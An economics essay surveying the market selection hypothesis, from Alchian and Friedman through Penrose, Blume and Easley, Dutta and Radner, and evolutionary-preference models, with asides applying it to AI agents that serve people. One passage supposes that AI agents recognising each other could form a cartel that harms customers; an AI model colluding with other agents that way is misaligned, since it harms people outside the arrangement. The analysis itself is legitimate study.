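# The market selection hypothesis in economics and what it implies for AI agents that serve people

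## What is the market selection hypothesis, and where did it come from?

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition leaves in the market only those who act as if they maximised profit or held correct beliefs. Firms that waste money close, and traders who misjudge what shares are worth lose their wealth to traders who judge better, without anyone having to intend the result. Most economic models assume that firms maximise profit with full knowledge of their costs and prices, and that investors have correct beliefs about what assets will pay. This is plainly false of many real people, and since about 1950 economists have used the hypothesis mainly to defend the assumption.

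*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey for an economics dictionary, lists three possible defences of that assumption. Individual mistakes might cancel out in total supply and demand, firms and investors might learn over time to behave as the models predict, or the market might drive out those who do not. Only the third is market selection. Unlike learning, it can change the population without any single firm changing its behaviour, because some firms grow while others shrink or close.

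### Alchian: the relatively fastest

The argument came out of a dispute about how businessmen set prices. In 1939 the economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen use a rule of thumb based on the full cost of production instead of the textbook calculation, in which a firm expands output until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. Richard Lester and Fritz Machlup were still debating the point in 1946. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces the reply by Armen Alchian, of the University of California at Los Angeles, to this dispute and to his work at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute. There he had found that the usual formulas for predicting the labour needed to build 1,000 aircraft were off by 25 percent on average. Alchian later said that Lester's and Machlup's positions were both irrelevant.

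Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) begins with the economist Gerhard Tintner's point that when the future is uncertain, each action has a spread of possible profits rather than a single profit. If one action has a higher average profit than another but also a wider spread, neither is the "maximum". So a manager cannot decide what to do by trying to maximise profit, although we can still say afterwards which firm earned most.

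On Alchian's account, firms that realise positive profits survive and those that make losses disappear, regardless of the reasoning behind either result. The test is also relative, like a race in which, Alchian wrote, the prize goes to "the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf."

To see how much of economics would still hold if nobody had foresight, he imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though the travellers don't. If the petrol is moved to another road, the traffic moves too, because cars that had run out of petrol there can start again, though no driver has changed course. In an example closer to real economics, wages rise and every businessman tells an interviewer that he does not adjust his labour force.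 Firms that happen to use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour, as textbook economics predicts.

Luck can look a lot like skill under this test. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players draw level. After ten years a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years a dozen or so. The chance that a pair is still playing falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so after a hundred times as many tosses, about a tenth as many pairs remain. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started and how large and frequent their bets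 were.

Real managers think about what they do, so Alchian then added imitation and experimentation to his account. He doubted that either takes a firm to its best position. Trial and error leads to an optimum only if the firm can tell whether each trial made things better, and only if it never has to do worse before it can do better. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock and still be far below the top of the mound. In a changing environment, the firm also cannot judge a trial by comparing this year's result with last year's.

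### From Alchian to Friedman

Stephen Enke, the colleague who had urged Alchian to write up his argument, extended it in 1951. In a passage that Blume and Easley quote, he argued that in the long run, where firms actively compete and are not isolated monopolies, the only survivors will be those that have managed, by luck or skill, "almost or completely, to optimize their position." He reasoned that such competition leaves a firm only the normal profit it needs to stay open, so a firm that falls much short of the best will not survive. Economists could then make predictions about an industry as if every firm knew how to maximise.

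Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in a 1953 essay on method. He argued that a business will prosper and acquire the resources to expand if its behaviour happens, for whatever reason, to match informed maximisation of returns. Otherwise it will lose resources, and can last only if somebody adds more from outside. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes his conclusion that, given natural selection, economists can accept profit maximisation largely because it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival." *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing* (Garcia Gojon, 2023) recounts his comparisons to a billiard player who makes his shots as if he could calculate the best path of the ball, and to leaves that grow as if they were trying to catch the most sunshine. Economists call this an as-if argument, meaning that it defends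 an assumption on the ground that survivors behave as if it were true, whatever they intend.

Friedman's claim is much stronger than Alchian's. Suppose the best possible way to run a bakery in some town would earn 100 a year, and the three ways that anyone has tried earn 30, earn 10 and lose 5. Under Alchian's test, the bakery with the loss closes and the one earning 30 can expand. Friedman's conclusion holds only if somebody has found the way that earns 100 and competition from that bakery turns the others' profits into losses. Alchian had already rejected this reasoning. He wrote that treating positive and maximum profit as the same thing under perfect competition hides an important difference behind "a very implausible assumption." He thought an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in expecting firms to converge on the action they would have picked with perfect foresight, since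 competition selects only among the actions firms have actually tried.

Levallois reads Alchian differently, and thinks he did expect industries to fill up with maximising firms and that Friedman departed from him less than some historians suppose. Alchian did write that survival conditions may push the survivors towards the optimum, which supports this reading. But he used that push to predict the direction in which an industry moves when wages or taxes change. A push towards the optimum is enough for that prediction, but it does not justify assuming that the industry has reached the optimum.

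In a student paper, Garcia Gojon built a very small model of the gap between avoiding losses and maximizing profit. Two firms each pick at random from nine combinations of inputs and outputs. A firm that makes a loss is replaced by a new one that picks at random, while a firm that doesn't make a loss repeats its choice. In the long run, both firms earn the maximum profit in only 16 percent of cases. In the rest, they settle permanently into a worse outcome. The model's assumptions are unfavorable to Alchian's argument, because firms that merely break even survive and a more profitable firm never outgrows a less profitable one. Still, the model isolates a real problem. If selection works only by removing firms that make losses, it stops once no firm is making a loss.

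### Penrose's objection

In 1952 Edith Penrose, an economist at Johns Hopkins University who later became known for a theory of how firms grow, attacked the use of biology to explain what happens to firms. Firms are run by people with purposes, and she thought an explanation that ignores those purposes leaves out the most useful thing economists know. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, also quotes her political complaint that attributing the growth of firms to laws of nature draws attention away from human decisions and from questions of ethics and public policy, and makes the outcome look natural, even inevitable. She also saw a contradiction, because economists who can say which firms will survive must know how to make a profit, which Alchian had said nobody knows.

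Alchian replied in 1953 that he had used the biological analogy only to help readers, and that an earlier draft had done without it. He answered the charge of contradiction by saying that knowing the conditions of survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a particular case. That seems right, since someone can know that low-cost foundries outlast high-cost ones without knowing how to run a low-cost foundry.

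Her rejoinder the same year contradicted him on the biology by quoting his own statement that the approach "embodies the principles of biological evolution and natural selection." She also made a better argument, that survival gives the same results as profit maximisation only if competition is intense, and nothing in a model of firms acting at random makes it intense. As Garcia Gojon summarises her, intense competition enters the model as a *deus ex machina*. In ordinary theory, the pressure comes from people who want profit, because they enter trades where margins are high and undercut the firms already there. Without that desire for profit, the pressure needs some other explanation.

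This objection has held up better than her hostility to biology, which she softened late in life. It is most damaging to the arguments of Enke and Friedman, which both require competition so severe that only the best firms survive. Alchian's argument is less vulnerable because it allows for a market in which firms make little effort.

### The version for traders

By the mid-1960s economists were making the same argument about financial markets. Paul Cootner put it most clearly in 1964, in a passage that Blume and Easley also quote. If some group of traders forecast share prices consistently better than average, he wrote, they would "accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight," and so bring the price closer to the true value. A market price depends on how much money backs each opinion, so a change in who holds the money changes the price even if nobody changes their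 mind. In separate work on how markets predict, Blume and Easley call this an old Chicago School argument that people often wrongly credit to Friedman.

In *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, Fama (1965) wanted to explain why, statistically, past price changes don't seem to help predict the next one. If one over-optimistic buyer draws in others, prices should rise in bubbles, and a run of rises would then predict more rises. Fama argued that some traders are good at estimating a share's intrinsic value, meaning the price that the company's earnings prospects justify. When the price rises above that value, they expect it to fall back, so they sell shares they own or have borrowed. With enough such traders, bubbles burst early or never form.

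Blume and Easley call this a selection argument "at least indirectly." It is indirect because Fama did not claim that skilled traders had got their money by being right in the past. He did think that their resources matter more than their number, and that one well-informed and well-funded specialist in each security might be enough. Cootner's mechanism would explain how the specialist got those funds. Like Alchian, Fama was cautious about luck. Over any short period some people will do much better than the market without skill, so only gains that stay above the market's over many periods identify a superior analyst.

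He also noticed that traders who profit from patterns in past prices eliminate both the patterns and the profit by trading on them. Analysts of intrinsic value keep their advantage because new information keeps arriving. This matters for selection because the profitability of a trading strategy can depend on how much money already follows it.

### Variation, inheritance and growth

A process of selection, in biology or in a market, needs members that differ, differences that last, and some effect of those differences on how fast the members grow or multiply. Economists use the word "type" for a fixed rule, belief or aim that an agent carries and that selection can make more or less common. Alchian matched imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. Spelled out for both kinds of market, the parts are roughly these:

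| | Firms | Traders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation | Deliberate innovation, and bad copies of other firms that turn out well | Different forecasts and different rules for choosing assets |
| Inheritance | Habits that persist inside a firm, and copying by other firms | A trader's steady way of forecasting, and the wealth carried into the next period |
| Differential growth | Reinvested profit, or capital from outside | Gains and losses from trading |

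Alchian's argument is weak on inheritance because he never specified what inside a firm carries its behaviour from one year to the next. Several critics, including Penrose, thought this was a serious gap. In his 1964 dissertation, Sidney Winter made the related criticism that Alchian had not separated actions from rules of action. A firm that does the right thing by accident makes money from it, but if the firm has no rule that would produce the same action again, the money funds something else. Winter's later work with Richard Nelson described firms that have lasting rules and grow by reinvesting their own profits, which economists call a retained-earnings dynamic.

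Selection also can't spread a method that nobody tries, however good it is. Alchian pointed out that how common a way of doing business becomes depends on both the chance that somebody tries it and the chance that it survives once tried.

When one type of investor's wealth grows faster than another's, its share of total wealth rises. If careful and careless investors start with equal wealth, and the wealth of the careful grows by 5 percent a year while that of the careless grows by 3 percent, the careful hold 72 percent of the total after 50 years and 98 percent after 200. In general, a type's share next year equals its share now, multiplied by its own growth factor and divided by the average growth factor of the whole market. Economists say that a type survives if its share of wealth or consumption does not tend to zero, vanishes if it does, and dominates if the share tends to one. The careless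 investors in this example vanish even though their wealth grows every year.

### Three claims under one name

People who appeal to market selection may mean any of these:

- Optimisers survive.
- Only optimisers survive.
- The economy ends up behaving as if only optimisers existed.

Here, an optimiser is anyone who acts as if they were maximising profit or held correct beliefs, however they came to act that way. A market can have survivors even if none of them is an optimiser, as in Alchian's race among loafers. The survival of optimisers also doesn't imply that only optimisers survive, because others may grow just as fast.

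Friedman wanted to justify models in which every firm maximises profit, so he needed the claim about the whole economy, but the mechanism he described bears only on which firms survive. Blume and Easley proved that the questions of which firms survive and how the whole economy behaves can have different answers. In their model, firms can grow only out of their own earnings. Under reasonable conditions only profit maximisers last, but prices and outputs need not settle where an economy of profit maximisers would put them, because money moving between firms changes prices, which alters which firm is the most profitable. Tjalling Koopmans had raised the worry in 1957. He wrote that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, "we should postulate that basis itself" and work out what follows from it.

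Prices can also look as if every investor were well informed while uninformed investors remain in the market. In the stock market Fama described, a few rich specialists keep prices near intrinsic value, and an ordinary investor who picks shares at random within a given class of risk does about as well as one who studies them.

The same questions arise for a human-serving AI agent, one that spends some of its output or effort on what people value, which may slow its own growth. It might give away part of what it earns, or turn down profitable work that would hurt somebody. If it competes for customers, capital or computing power with agents that put everything into expansion, it is like a firm with an expensive aim. Even a small gap in growth, if it lasts, will shrink its share of total wealth toward zero while its own wealth is still rising. Whether there is such a gap depends on its actual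 rivals, which may grow slowly for other reasons, and on how much people will pay to be served.

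## Does competition leave only the firms that maximise profit?

Friedman described natural selection among firms without giving a model. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, tried to check the argument with small formal models of an industry. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalled that Friedman's conclusion had turned out to depend on several assumptions Friedman never mentioned. Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, proved a theorem about selection in a competitive industry and stated its assumptions. In a dictionary entry, *Competition and Selection* (2008), he described the claim that firms must maximise profit to survive as an informal summary of a class of theorems that need strong assumptions.

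### Growth from retained earnings

The best-known model of this kind is in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which Winter wrote with Richard Nelson. They treated a firm as a bundle of routines, or lasting rules, for buying, producing, pricing and investing. They thought finding the most profitable action can take more skill and computation than real firms have, so the firms in their model don't try to find it. A firm with good routines earns more and reinvests more, so its routines come to govern more of the industry.

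If s is a firm's share of the industry's capital and g its growth rate, the share changes by the same rule as an investor's share of wealth:

s (next year) = s (this year) × (1 + g) / (1 + G)

where G is the average growth rate of all the firms, weighted by their shares. If firms grow only by reinvesting, g is the firm's rate of return multiplied by the fraction of its profit that it keeps.

Suppose two firms start with equal capital. One earns 10 percent a year on its capital, the other earns 8 percent, and both reinvest everything. The ratio of their sizes grows by a factor of 1.10/1.08 each year, so after 100 years the first firm is about six times as large as the second and has 86 percent of their combined capital. If the first firm instead pays its owners 3 percent of its capital each year, it grows at 7 percent. After 100 years it is only 39 percent as large as the second firm, although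 it earned the higher rate of return every year.

Selection acts on growth, so profit matters only to the extent that a firm reinvests it. A firm that earns 10 percent and reinvests more than four fifths of it will outgrow a rival that earns 8 percent and reinvests everything. A given sum slows growth by the same amount whether it goes to dividends, a company jet or charity. An AI agent that earns 10 percent could spend 1 point of it on people and still outgrow that rival, but it would fall behind if it spent 3 points, unless the spending brought in business.

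For the most profitable rule to take over, the first firm must also keep earning more than its rival however large it gets. Nelson and Winter ensured this by fixing prices and giving every firm access to the same technology. Blume and Easley's survey explains that there is then a single fittest firm, and the retained-earnings dynamic selects it. But Nelson and Winter warned that the ranking of rules by profitability "may not be invariant with respect to market conditions."

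### Patient and impatient owners

In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, owners choose the payout, which the example above took as given. Each firm has one owner, who receives its revenue every period, consumes part of it and spends the rest on inputs for the next period's production. Nobody can borrow or invest in anyone else's firm. How much an owner reinvests depends partly on their discount factor, a number below one that measures how much they value the next period relative to this one and is higher for more patient owners.

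Blume and Easley proved that an owner's survival depends on the owner's discount factor multiplied by the return on an extra unit of investment. If this product is higher for one owner than for another by a lasting margin, the second owner's consumption and share of capital both tend to zero.

The proof compares what an extra unit of consumption is worth to each owner. Each owner invests until consuming a unit today is worth as much to them as the discounted return from investing it. Over time, an extra unit therefore becomes more and more valuable to the owner with the lower product, relative to its value to the favoured owner. Total output is limited, so the value of an extra unit to the favoured owner can't fall to nothing. Its value to the less favoured owner must then rise without limit, which happens only if that owner's consumption shrinks to nothing. Running the firm down is still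 this owner's best plan, given their impatience and the firm's returns.

A patient owner can therefore make up for poor management. If owners have logarithmic preferences, a standard assumption, they reinvest a fraction of their revenue equal to their discount factor. An owner who turns 100 into 110 each year and has a discount factor of 0.95 reinvests 104.5. An owner who turns 100 into only 108, but has a discount factor of 0.98, reinvests 105.8 and ends up with the whole market.

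If owners are equally patient and use the same technology, those who maximise profit drive out those who consistently fail to, as Friedman thought. But a badly run firm survives if it is the only producer of something people cannot do without, because the price of its product and its rate of return rise without limit as its output shrinks.

### Why maximising dividends ends in bankruptcy

The models above have no randomness, whereas Alchian's argument began with uncertainty. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, studied a firm whose earnings are random but positive on average. Earnings add to the firm's stock of capital, losses reduce it, and the owner can withdraw money at any time. The firm goes bankrupt if the stock reaches zero.

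They defined profit as the expected total of all withdrawals, discounted at the market rate of interest. They considered using earnings instead, but an owner who maximises total earnings never withdraws anything, so the investors never get any money back.

A firm whose owner maximises profit in Dutta and Radner's sense is certain to go bankrupt eventually. While the firm has little money, an extra unit is worth more kept in the firm than paid out to the owner, because it protects the firm against a run of losses. Each further unit adds less protection. At the level Dutta and Radner call the barrier, an extra unit is worth the same either way, and the owner withdraws everything above that level. The firm's money therefore never rises past the barrier, and each time it reaches the barrier, the firm has some chance of losing everything before it gets back there. If that chance is 1 percent,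 the firm has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 such rounds and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500.

Bankruptcy can still take a long time. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Under Dutta and Radner's formulas, the barrier is about 84, and a firm that starts at the barrier lasts about 120 years on average.

Now suppose the owner of the same firm, also starting with 84, withdraws a steady 8 a year. The firm earns more than that on average, so its stock tends to grow, and the larger the stock, the less likely it is that losses will wipe it out. The chance that the firm never fails is

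1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / v)

where m is average yearly earnings, w is the yearly withdrawal, y is the starting stock and v is the variance of earnings (the square of the standard deviation, here 400). This comes to 57 percent, or 88 percent if the owner withdraws only 5 a year. Safety is expensive, though. The discounted withdrawals are worth about 134 at 8 a year, compared with 200 for the owner who maximises profit.

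Dutta and Radner argue that investors may still fund a firm that gives up so much value, because firms differ in how much they can return. In a competitive capital market, the least productive firm that still gets funds sets the return investors require, and better firms can produce more than that. If a firm could return 1.50 for every unit invested and investors require only 1.20, its owner can give them 80 percent of what a profit maximiser would have withdrawn and leave the other 20 percent in the firm. When the profit maximiser's firm would have gone under, this one may still have money. By then the investors have had their full market return, and the owner can switch to steady withdrawals below average earnings, which gives the firm some chance of lasting for ever.

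If new firms keep arriving, the ones that never fail accumulate, while profit maximisers eventually fail and are replaced. Suppose 100 profit maximisers start up each year and last 30 years on average, and 10 firms that will never fail also start up each year. About 3,000 profit maximisers are then in business at any time, and the permanent firms outnumber them after 300 years. In the long run, the profit maximisers' share of all firms tends to zero.

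This theorem is about the number of firms, so it may give the wrong idea of who ends up with the money. An owner who maximises profit withdraws it along the way and can spend it or invest it elsewhere. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to make up most of the population, while the few remaining profit maximisers come to hold most of the wealth.

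The theorem also assumes that bankruptcy is final, but the owners of a good firm that has run out of money would often put in more. Dutta and Radner reply that if each rescue costs more than the last, owners will eventually give up and scrap the firm. They concede that a large reserve may attract a takeover, and that this threat may keep reserves down.

Friedman's argument could still hold, but only if imitation is perfect. If anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, no firm has any slack, and investors fund only profit maximisers. In Dutta and Radner's model, any delay in copying restores some slack. Software is much easier to copy than a steelworks, so the exception for perfect imitation may matter more for AI agents than for the firms Dutta and Radner had in mind.

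### When prices move

Blume and Easley modelled the selection process itself, as Koopmans had asked, in a whole economy and under conditions that favour Friedman's argument. All owners are equally patient, and for every technology there is at least one owner who uses it to maximise profit. They showed that if the economy settles into a steady state that can recover from small disturbances, that state is one textbook theory would predict, but the economy may never settle.

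In the first example, two firms turn the same input into two goods, x and y. From each unit of input, firm 1 makes one unit of x and a little y, while firm 2 makes one unit of y and almost no x. People use the goods together, like nuts and bolts, so the price of either falls steeply when there is too much of it. In one version, the economy is in balance when firm 1 has 53 percent of the capital.

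Suppose firm 1 starts with 60 percent of the input. It makes too much x, the price of x drops, and firm 1 takes a loss while firm 2 makes a large profit. Firm 1 can then afford only 40 percent of the input. It makes too little x, the price rises sharply, and its share jumps to 81 percent. Over the next two periods its share falls to 33 percent and then rises to 91 percent. Each correction overshoots because firms reinvest a fixed fraction of their revenue, regardless of how the extra output will affect prices.

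Those figures are for goods so complementary that a 1 percent rise in the quantity of x relative to y cuts x's relative price by 4 percent. If the same rise cuts the price by less than about 2.5 percent, the swings die out. Otherwise the economy never produces the mix of goods that people want, even though both firms maximise profit with the money they have.

In a second example, with four firms, the efficient ones can lose everything. Firms 1 and 2 together can make more of both goods from a given amount of input than firm 3 or firm 4 can, so an efficient economy would use only firms 1 and 2. The table shows what each firm makes from one unit of input, and what 1 unit of capital becomes after two periods if the firm reinvests all its revenue and the input costs 1. The steady prices are those at which firms 1 and 2 break even. The swinging prices are invented for illustration. In one period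 x sells for 1.8 and y for 0.2, and the prices swap in the next.

| Firm | Output of x | Output of y | Capital after two periods, steady prices | Capital after two periods, swinging prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Firm 4 does worst of the four when prices are steady but best when they swing. It makes a fair amount of both goods, so it never has a very good period or a very bad one. A bad period harms growth more than an equally good one helps it, since capital that halves and then grows by half ends up at three quarters of its original value. Firm 3 benefits less because it is nearly as specialised as firm 1.

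In Blume and Easley's simulations, the inefficient firm 4 begins to survive once a 1 percent rise in the relative quantity of a good cuts its relative price by about 2.8 percent. If the price falls by more than about 8.6 percent, which is an extreme case, only firm 4 and firm 3, which is also inefficient, survive. When the goods are even stronger complements, so that the price falls further still, an entrepreneur who arrives with firm 1's better technology loses their capital, even if they start with a third of all the capital in the economy.

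If firms 1 and 2 merged, their joint owner would divide the capital sensibly between the two and drive firms 3 and 4 out. As separate firms, they cannot move money to where it will earn most in the next period. Blume and Easley doubt that learning would help, since the problem remains even when each firm makes the most of its own technology. The examples don't show how common such industries are, but they refute the general claim that selection by retained earnings leads to an efficient economy.

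### When investors supply the money

A capital market can move money between firms. If every investor forecasts correctly, nobody funds a firm that wastes its inputs or is about to make a loss, and the economy follows the textbook path from the start. Blume and Easley don't think this supports the market selection hypothesis, because the inefficient firms never open and so no selection takes place.

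If some investors forecast badly, inefficient firms can get money and stay open for as long as those investors keep funding them. The firms' survival then depends on whether those investors lose their wealth. One of Blume and Easley's examples adds a third technology to the two-firm economy. This technology makes only 80 percent of what firm 2 would make from the same input. A mistaken investor always puts 87.5 percent of their savings into firm 1 and the rest into the third technology. A second investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone were well informed, and divides their savings between firms 1 and 2.

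The second investor forecasts correctly only if they own the whole economy. If the mistaken investor has even a small share of the wealth, the second investor puts too little into firm 1, and its return rises. The mistaken investor has most of their money in firm 1, so they earn more overall despite the waste. Unless the second investor starts with about 99.94 percent of the wealth, the mistaken investor survives and the wasteful technology stays in use.

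Blume and Easley chose the second investor's rule for dividing money to produce this result, and they note that other rules can lead to the textbook outcome. An investor who could forecast returns correctly whatever everyone else did would also take over, at least with logarithmic preferences and equal patience. But this would require anticipating and offsetting every mistake others made, which Blume and Easley think is too much to assume.

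Friedman made an exception for businesses that get money from outside. When there is a capital market, this exception covers any firm with loyal backers, whether they misjudge its prospects or know its aims are costly and are willing to pay for them. Such a firm can last as long as its backers have money and keep putting it in.

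## Can an agent that does not aim at profit earn more than one that does?

In the models so far, a firm with a costly aim needs something to make up for the cost, such as a patient owner or loyal backers. Those firms take market prices as given and do not try to influence one another. With only a few competitors, a firm's aim can change what the others do, so a firm that aims at something other than profit may earn more than one that aims at profit.

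In a Cournot duopoly, two firms sell the same good and choose their outputs at the same time. Suppose the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If one firm makes 30 units, the other earns (60 − q) × q from making q units, which is highest when q is also 30. So if both maximise profit, each makes 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 900. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output.

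### Earning less and getting ahead

Suppose the first firm raises its output to 45 while the second stays at 30. The price falls to 25, so the first firm earns 675, a quarter less than before, and the second earns 450, half as much as before.

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, argued against Friedman that a firm with market power can become more likely to survive than its competitors by departing from profit maximisation. This behaviour, which Schaffer called spiteful, lowers the firm's own chance of survival but lowers its competitors' chances even more.

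The two firms earn the same margin on every unit, so the larger one earns more whenever the price is above cost. The first firm's lead in profit over the second is (90 − q₁ − q₂) × (q₁ − q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs. This lead is highest at q₁ = 45 whatever the second firm produces, so a firm that cares only about its lead will always produce 45 units. If both firms do so, the price falls to 10 and neither makes a profit.

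Firms can end up there without any spite. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) studies firms that tend to copy successful behaviour and occasionally experiment. In the long run they all produce the competitive output, the amount they would choose if they took the price as given. In the duopoly this is 45 each. Starting from 30 each, a firm that tries 45 earns more than its rival, so the rival copies it. From 45 each, a firm that tries 40 earns 200 while its rival earns 225, and a firm that tries 50 loses 250 while its rival loses 225. In both cases the experimenter does worse than its rival, so it copies the rival and returns to 45. Imitation, which Alchian treated as the market's form of heredity, removes all the profit here.

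Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that this result fails in theory if the firms' costs differ even slightly. Suppose one firm's unit cost is 9 instead of 10 and both firms produce 45 units. If the lower-cost firm cuts its output to 44, it earns 88 while its rival earns 45, and the rival may copy the cut even though lower costs explain most of the difference. Outputs can then drift, and the firms spend some time at every output level they could share. In laboratory markets, however, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well. In another Cournot experiment, Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that people were drawn to imitation at first but later learned to behave differently.

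Spite helps a firm only against the rivals it hurts. Suppose an economy has many separate duopolies, and every firm starts with capital of 3,000 and reinvests all its profit. In an ordinary duopoly, both firms grow by 30 percent. In the one with a spiteful firm, that firm grows by 22.5 percent and its rival by 15 percent. The spiteful firm outgrows its rival, but both fall behind the firms in other markets. A bank that lends to whichever of two local firms did better would favour the spiteful firm, but an investor who could choose among all the markets would not.

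The effect also weakens as the number of firms grows. With nine firms in this market, each produces 9 units if all maximise profit and 10 at the competitive output, so there is little room for spite.

### Commitments that a rival can see

When the first firm made 45, the second kept making 30, but its most profitable reply is 22.5. If it sees that the first firm is committed to 45 and cuts back to 22.5, the price is 32.5, the first firm earns 1,012.5 and the second earns 506.25. The first firm then earns more than its rival and more than it would have earned by maximising profit.

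The first firm's commitment has to be binding, because once the second firm has settled on 22.5 units, the first could earn 1,139 by making only 33.75. If the second firm had expected this, it would not have cut back so far. Thomas Schelling wrote about the value of such commitments in 1960, and in the 1980s several economists noticed that a firm could make one by hiring a manager with the right incentives.

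Fershtman and Judd (1987) worked this out in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* for owners who care only about profit. In their duopoly, the owners first decide how to pay their managers, and the managers then choose outputs, each knowing how the other is paid. An owner can reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue. Rewarding sales revenue makes the manager act as if each unit cost less to produce, so it has the same effect on output as a bonus for every unit sold. The owner can lower the manager's fixed pay to offset the bonus, so the bonus itself costs the owner nothing.

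In the duopoly, Fershtman and Judd's formulas give a bonus of 18 a unit. The table shows the two owners' profits, with the first owner's listed first.

| | Second owner rewards profit only | Second owner adds the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First owner rewards profit only** | 900 and 900 | 576 and 1,008 |
| **First owner adds the bonus** | 1,008 and 576 | 648 and 648 |

Each owner does better with the bonus, whether or not the other uses it. When both use it, each firm makes 36 units and earns 648, so the owners are worse off than if neither used it. Customers are better off because the price drops from 40 to 28.

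The gain comes entirely from the other manager's reaction. If the second owner had ordered their manager to make 30 units, the first owner could not have pushed that output down and would have had no reason to offer a bonus. With demand and costs known in advance, both owners could give such orders and keep 900 each. Fershtman and Judd think real owners avoid fixed orders because they want their managers to respond to conditions the owners can't foresee.

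They also proved that managers become profit maximisers as the number of firms grows. In this market the bonus falls from about 8 with ten firms to 0.9 with a hundred. A monopolist has no reason to offer one, so the distortion is confined to industries with a few competing firms.

It also reverses if firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. Fershtman and Judd found that owners then reward managers for keeping sales low, because when one firm raises its price, its rival's best response is to raise its own. Both firms earn more than ordinary profit maximisers would, and customers pay more. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also concluded that delegation makes competition in quantities more like perfect competition and competition in prices more like collusion.

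### How preferences evolve

An owner can choose a manager's aims, but selection could produce the same aims without anybody choosing them. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to study this, now called the indirect evolutionary approach. In the approach, each agent does whatever best satisfies its own preferences, but those preferences spread according to the agent's material success, such as the money it makes or the offspring it has.

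Retaliation is a simple case. A shopkeeper who spends 20 chasing a thief who took 10 loses money on every chase, but thieves who know he does this will rob somebody else. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) argues that newcomers with a built-in incentive to return harm can reproduce more successfully, even though retaliating cannot undo the harm.

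Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved a much more general result in *What to maximize if you must*. They described an agent's aim as its actual payoff plus a bias, such as concern for a rival, spite or overconfidence. The bias can have any strength, positive or negative, and at zero strength the agent maximises its payoff. In almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias, some nonzero strength raises the actual payoff of an agent whose opponent has no bias. "Almost every" means roughly that a game picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. So if more successful types spread at the expense of less successful ones, the population never settles on agents that only maximise their payoffs.

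To see why, suppose each firm in the duopoly starts at 30 units, and a slight bias towards output leads the first to make 31. If the second firm did not react, the first would earn 899 instead of 900. But the second firm sees the bias and cuts back to 29.5, which raises the first firm's profit to 914.5. The direct loss is small because 30 was the most profitable output, and profit is nearly flat around its highest point. Making the bias ten times smaller makes the direct loss a hundred times smaller, but the gain from the rival's reaction only about ten times smaller. So a small enough bias in the right direction always raises profit, unless the rival's reaction makes no difference to it.

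The proof requires actions that can vary by small amounts, as output can. It also does not show whether a little concern for the rival helps or hurts, only that a little spite has the opposite effect.

In one of Heifetz and colleagues' examples, firms overestimate what they earn from each unit they sell. If the two firms' products are almost perfect substitutes and the other numbers are the same as in the duopoly, the population settles on an overestimate close to 18 a unit. This matches the bonus the owners chose, although nobody designed the bias. Each firm produces about 36 units and earns about 648. The bias spreads because it helps each firm against less biased rivals, but once every firm has it, they all earn less than they would if none did.

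The outcome is different if agents can have any preference, not just one kind of bias. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2007 that when agents can see one another's preferences, a stable population must be efficient, meaning agents get as much as they can from playing together. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* traces the reasoning to Arthur Robson's 1990 work on what became known as the secret handshake. Suppose a few newcomers enter a population of firms that produce 36 units each. Against an ordinary firm, a newcomer also produces 36, so it earns the same. When two newcomers recognise each other, they produce only 22.5 units each and earn more, 1,012.5 each, so their type spreads.

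"Efficient" here refers only to the two players. The newcomers have formed a cartel, and their customers pay 55 a unit instead of 28. A population of AI agents could be efficient in this sense and still harm people outside the game.

### When nobody can see the aim

Dekel and his co-authors also studied the case where nobody can observe another agent's preferences. A stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the game in actual payoffs, which in the duopoly means 30 units each. Several other economists proved related results. Heifetz and colleagues accept that maximising payoffs is evolutionarily stable when preferences are completely hidden.

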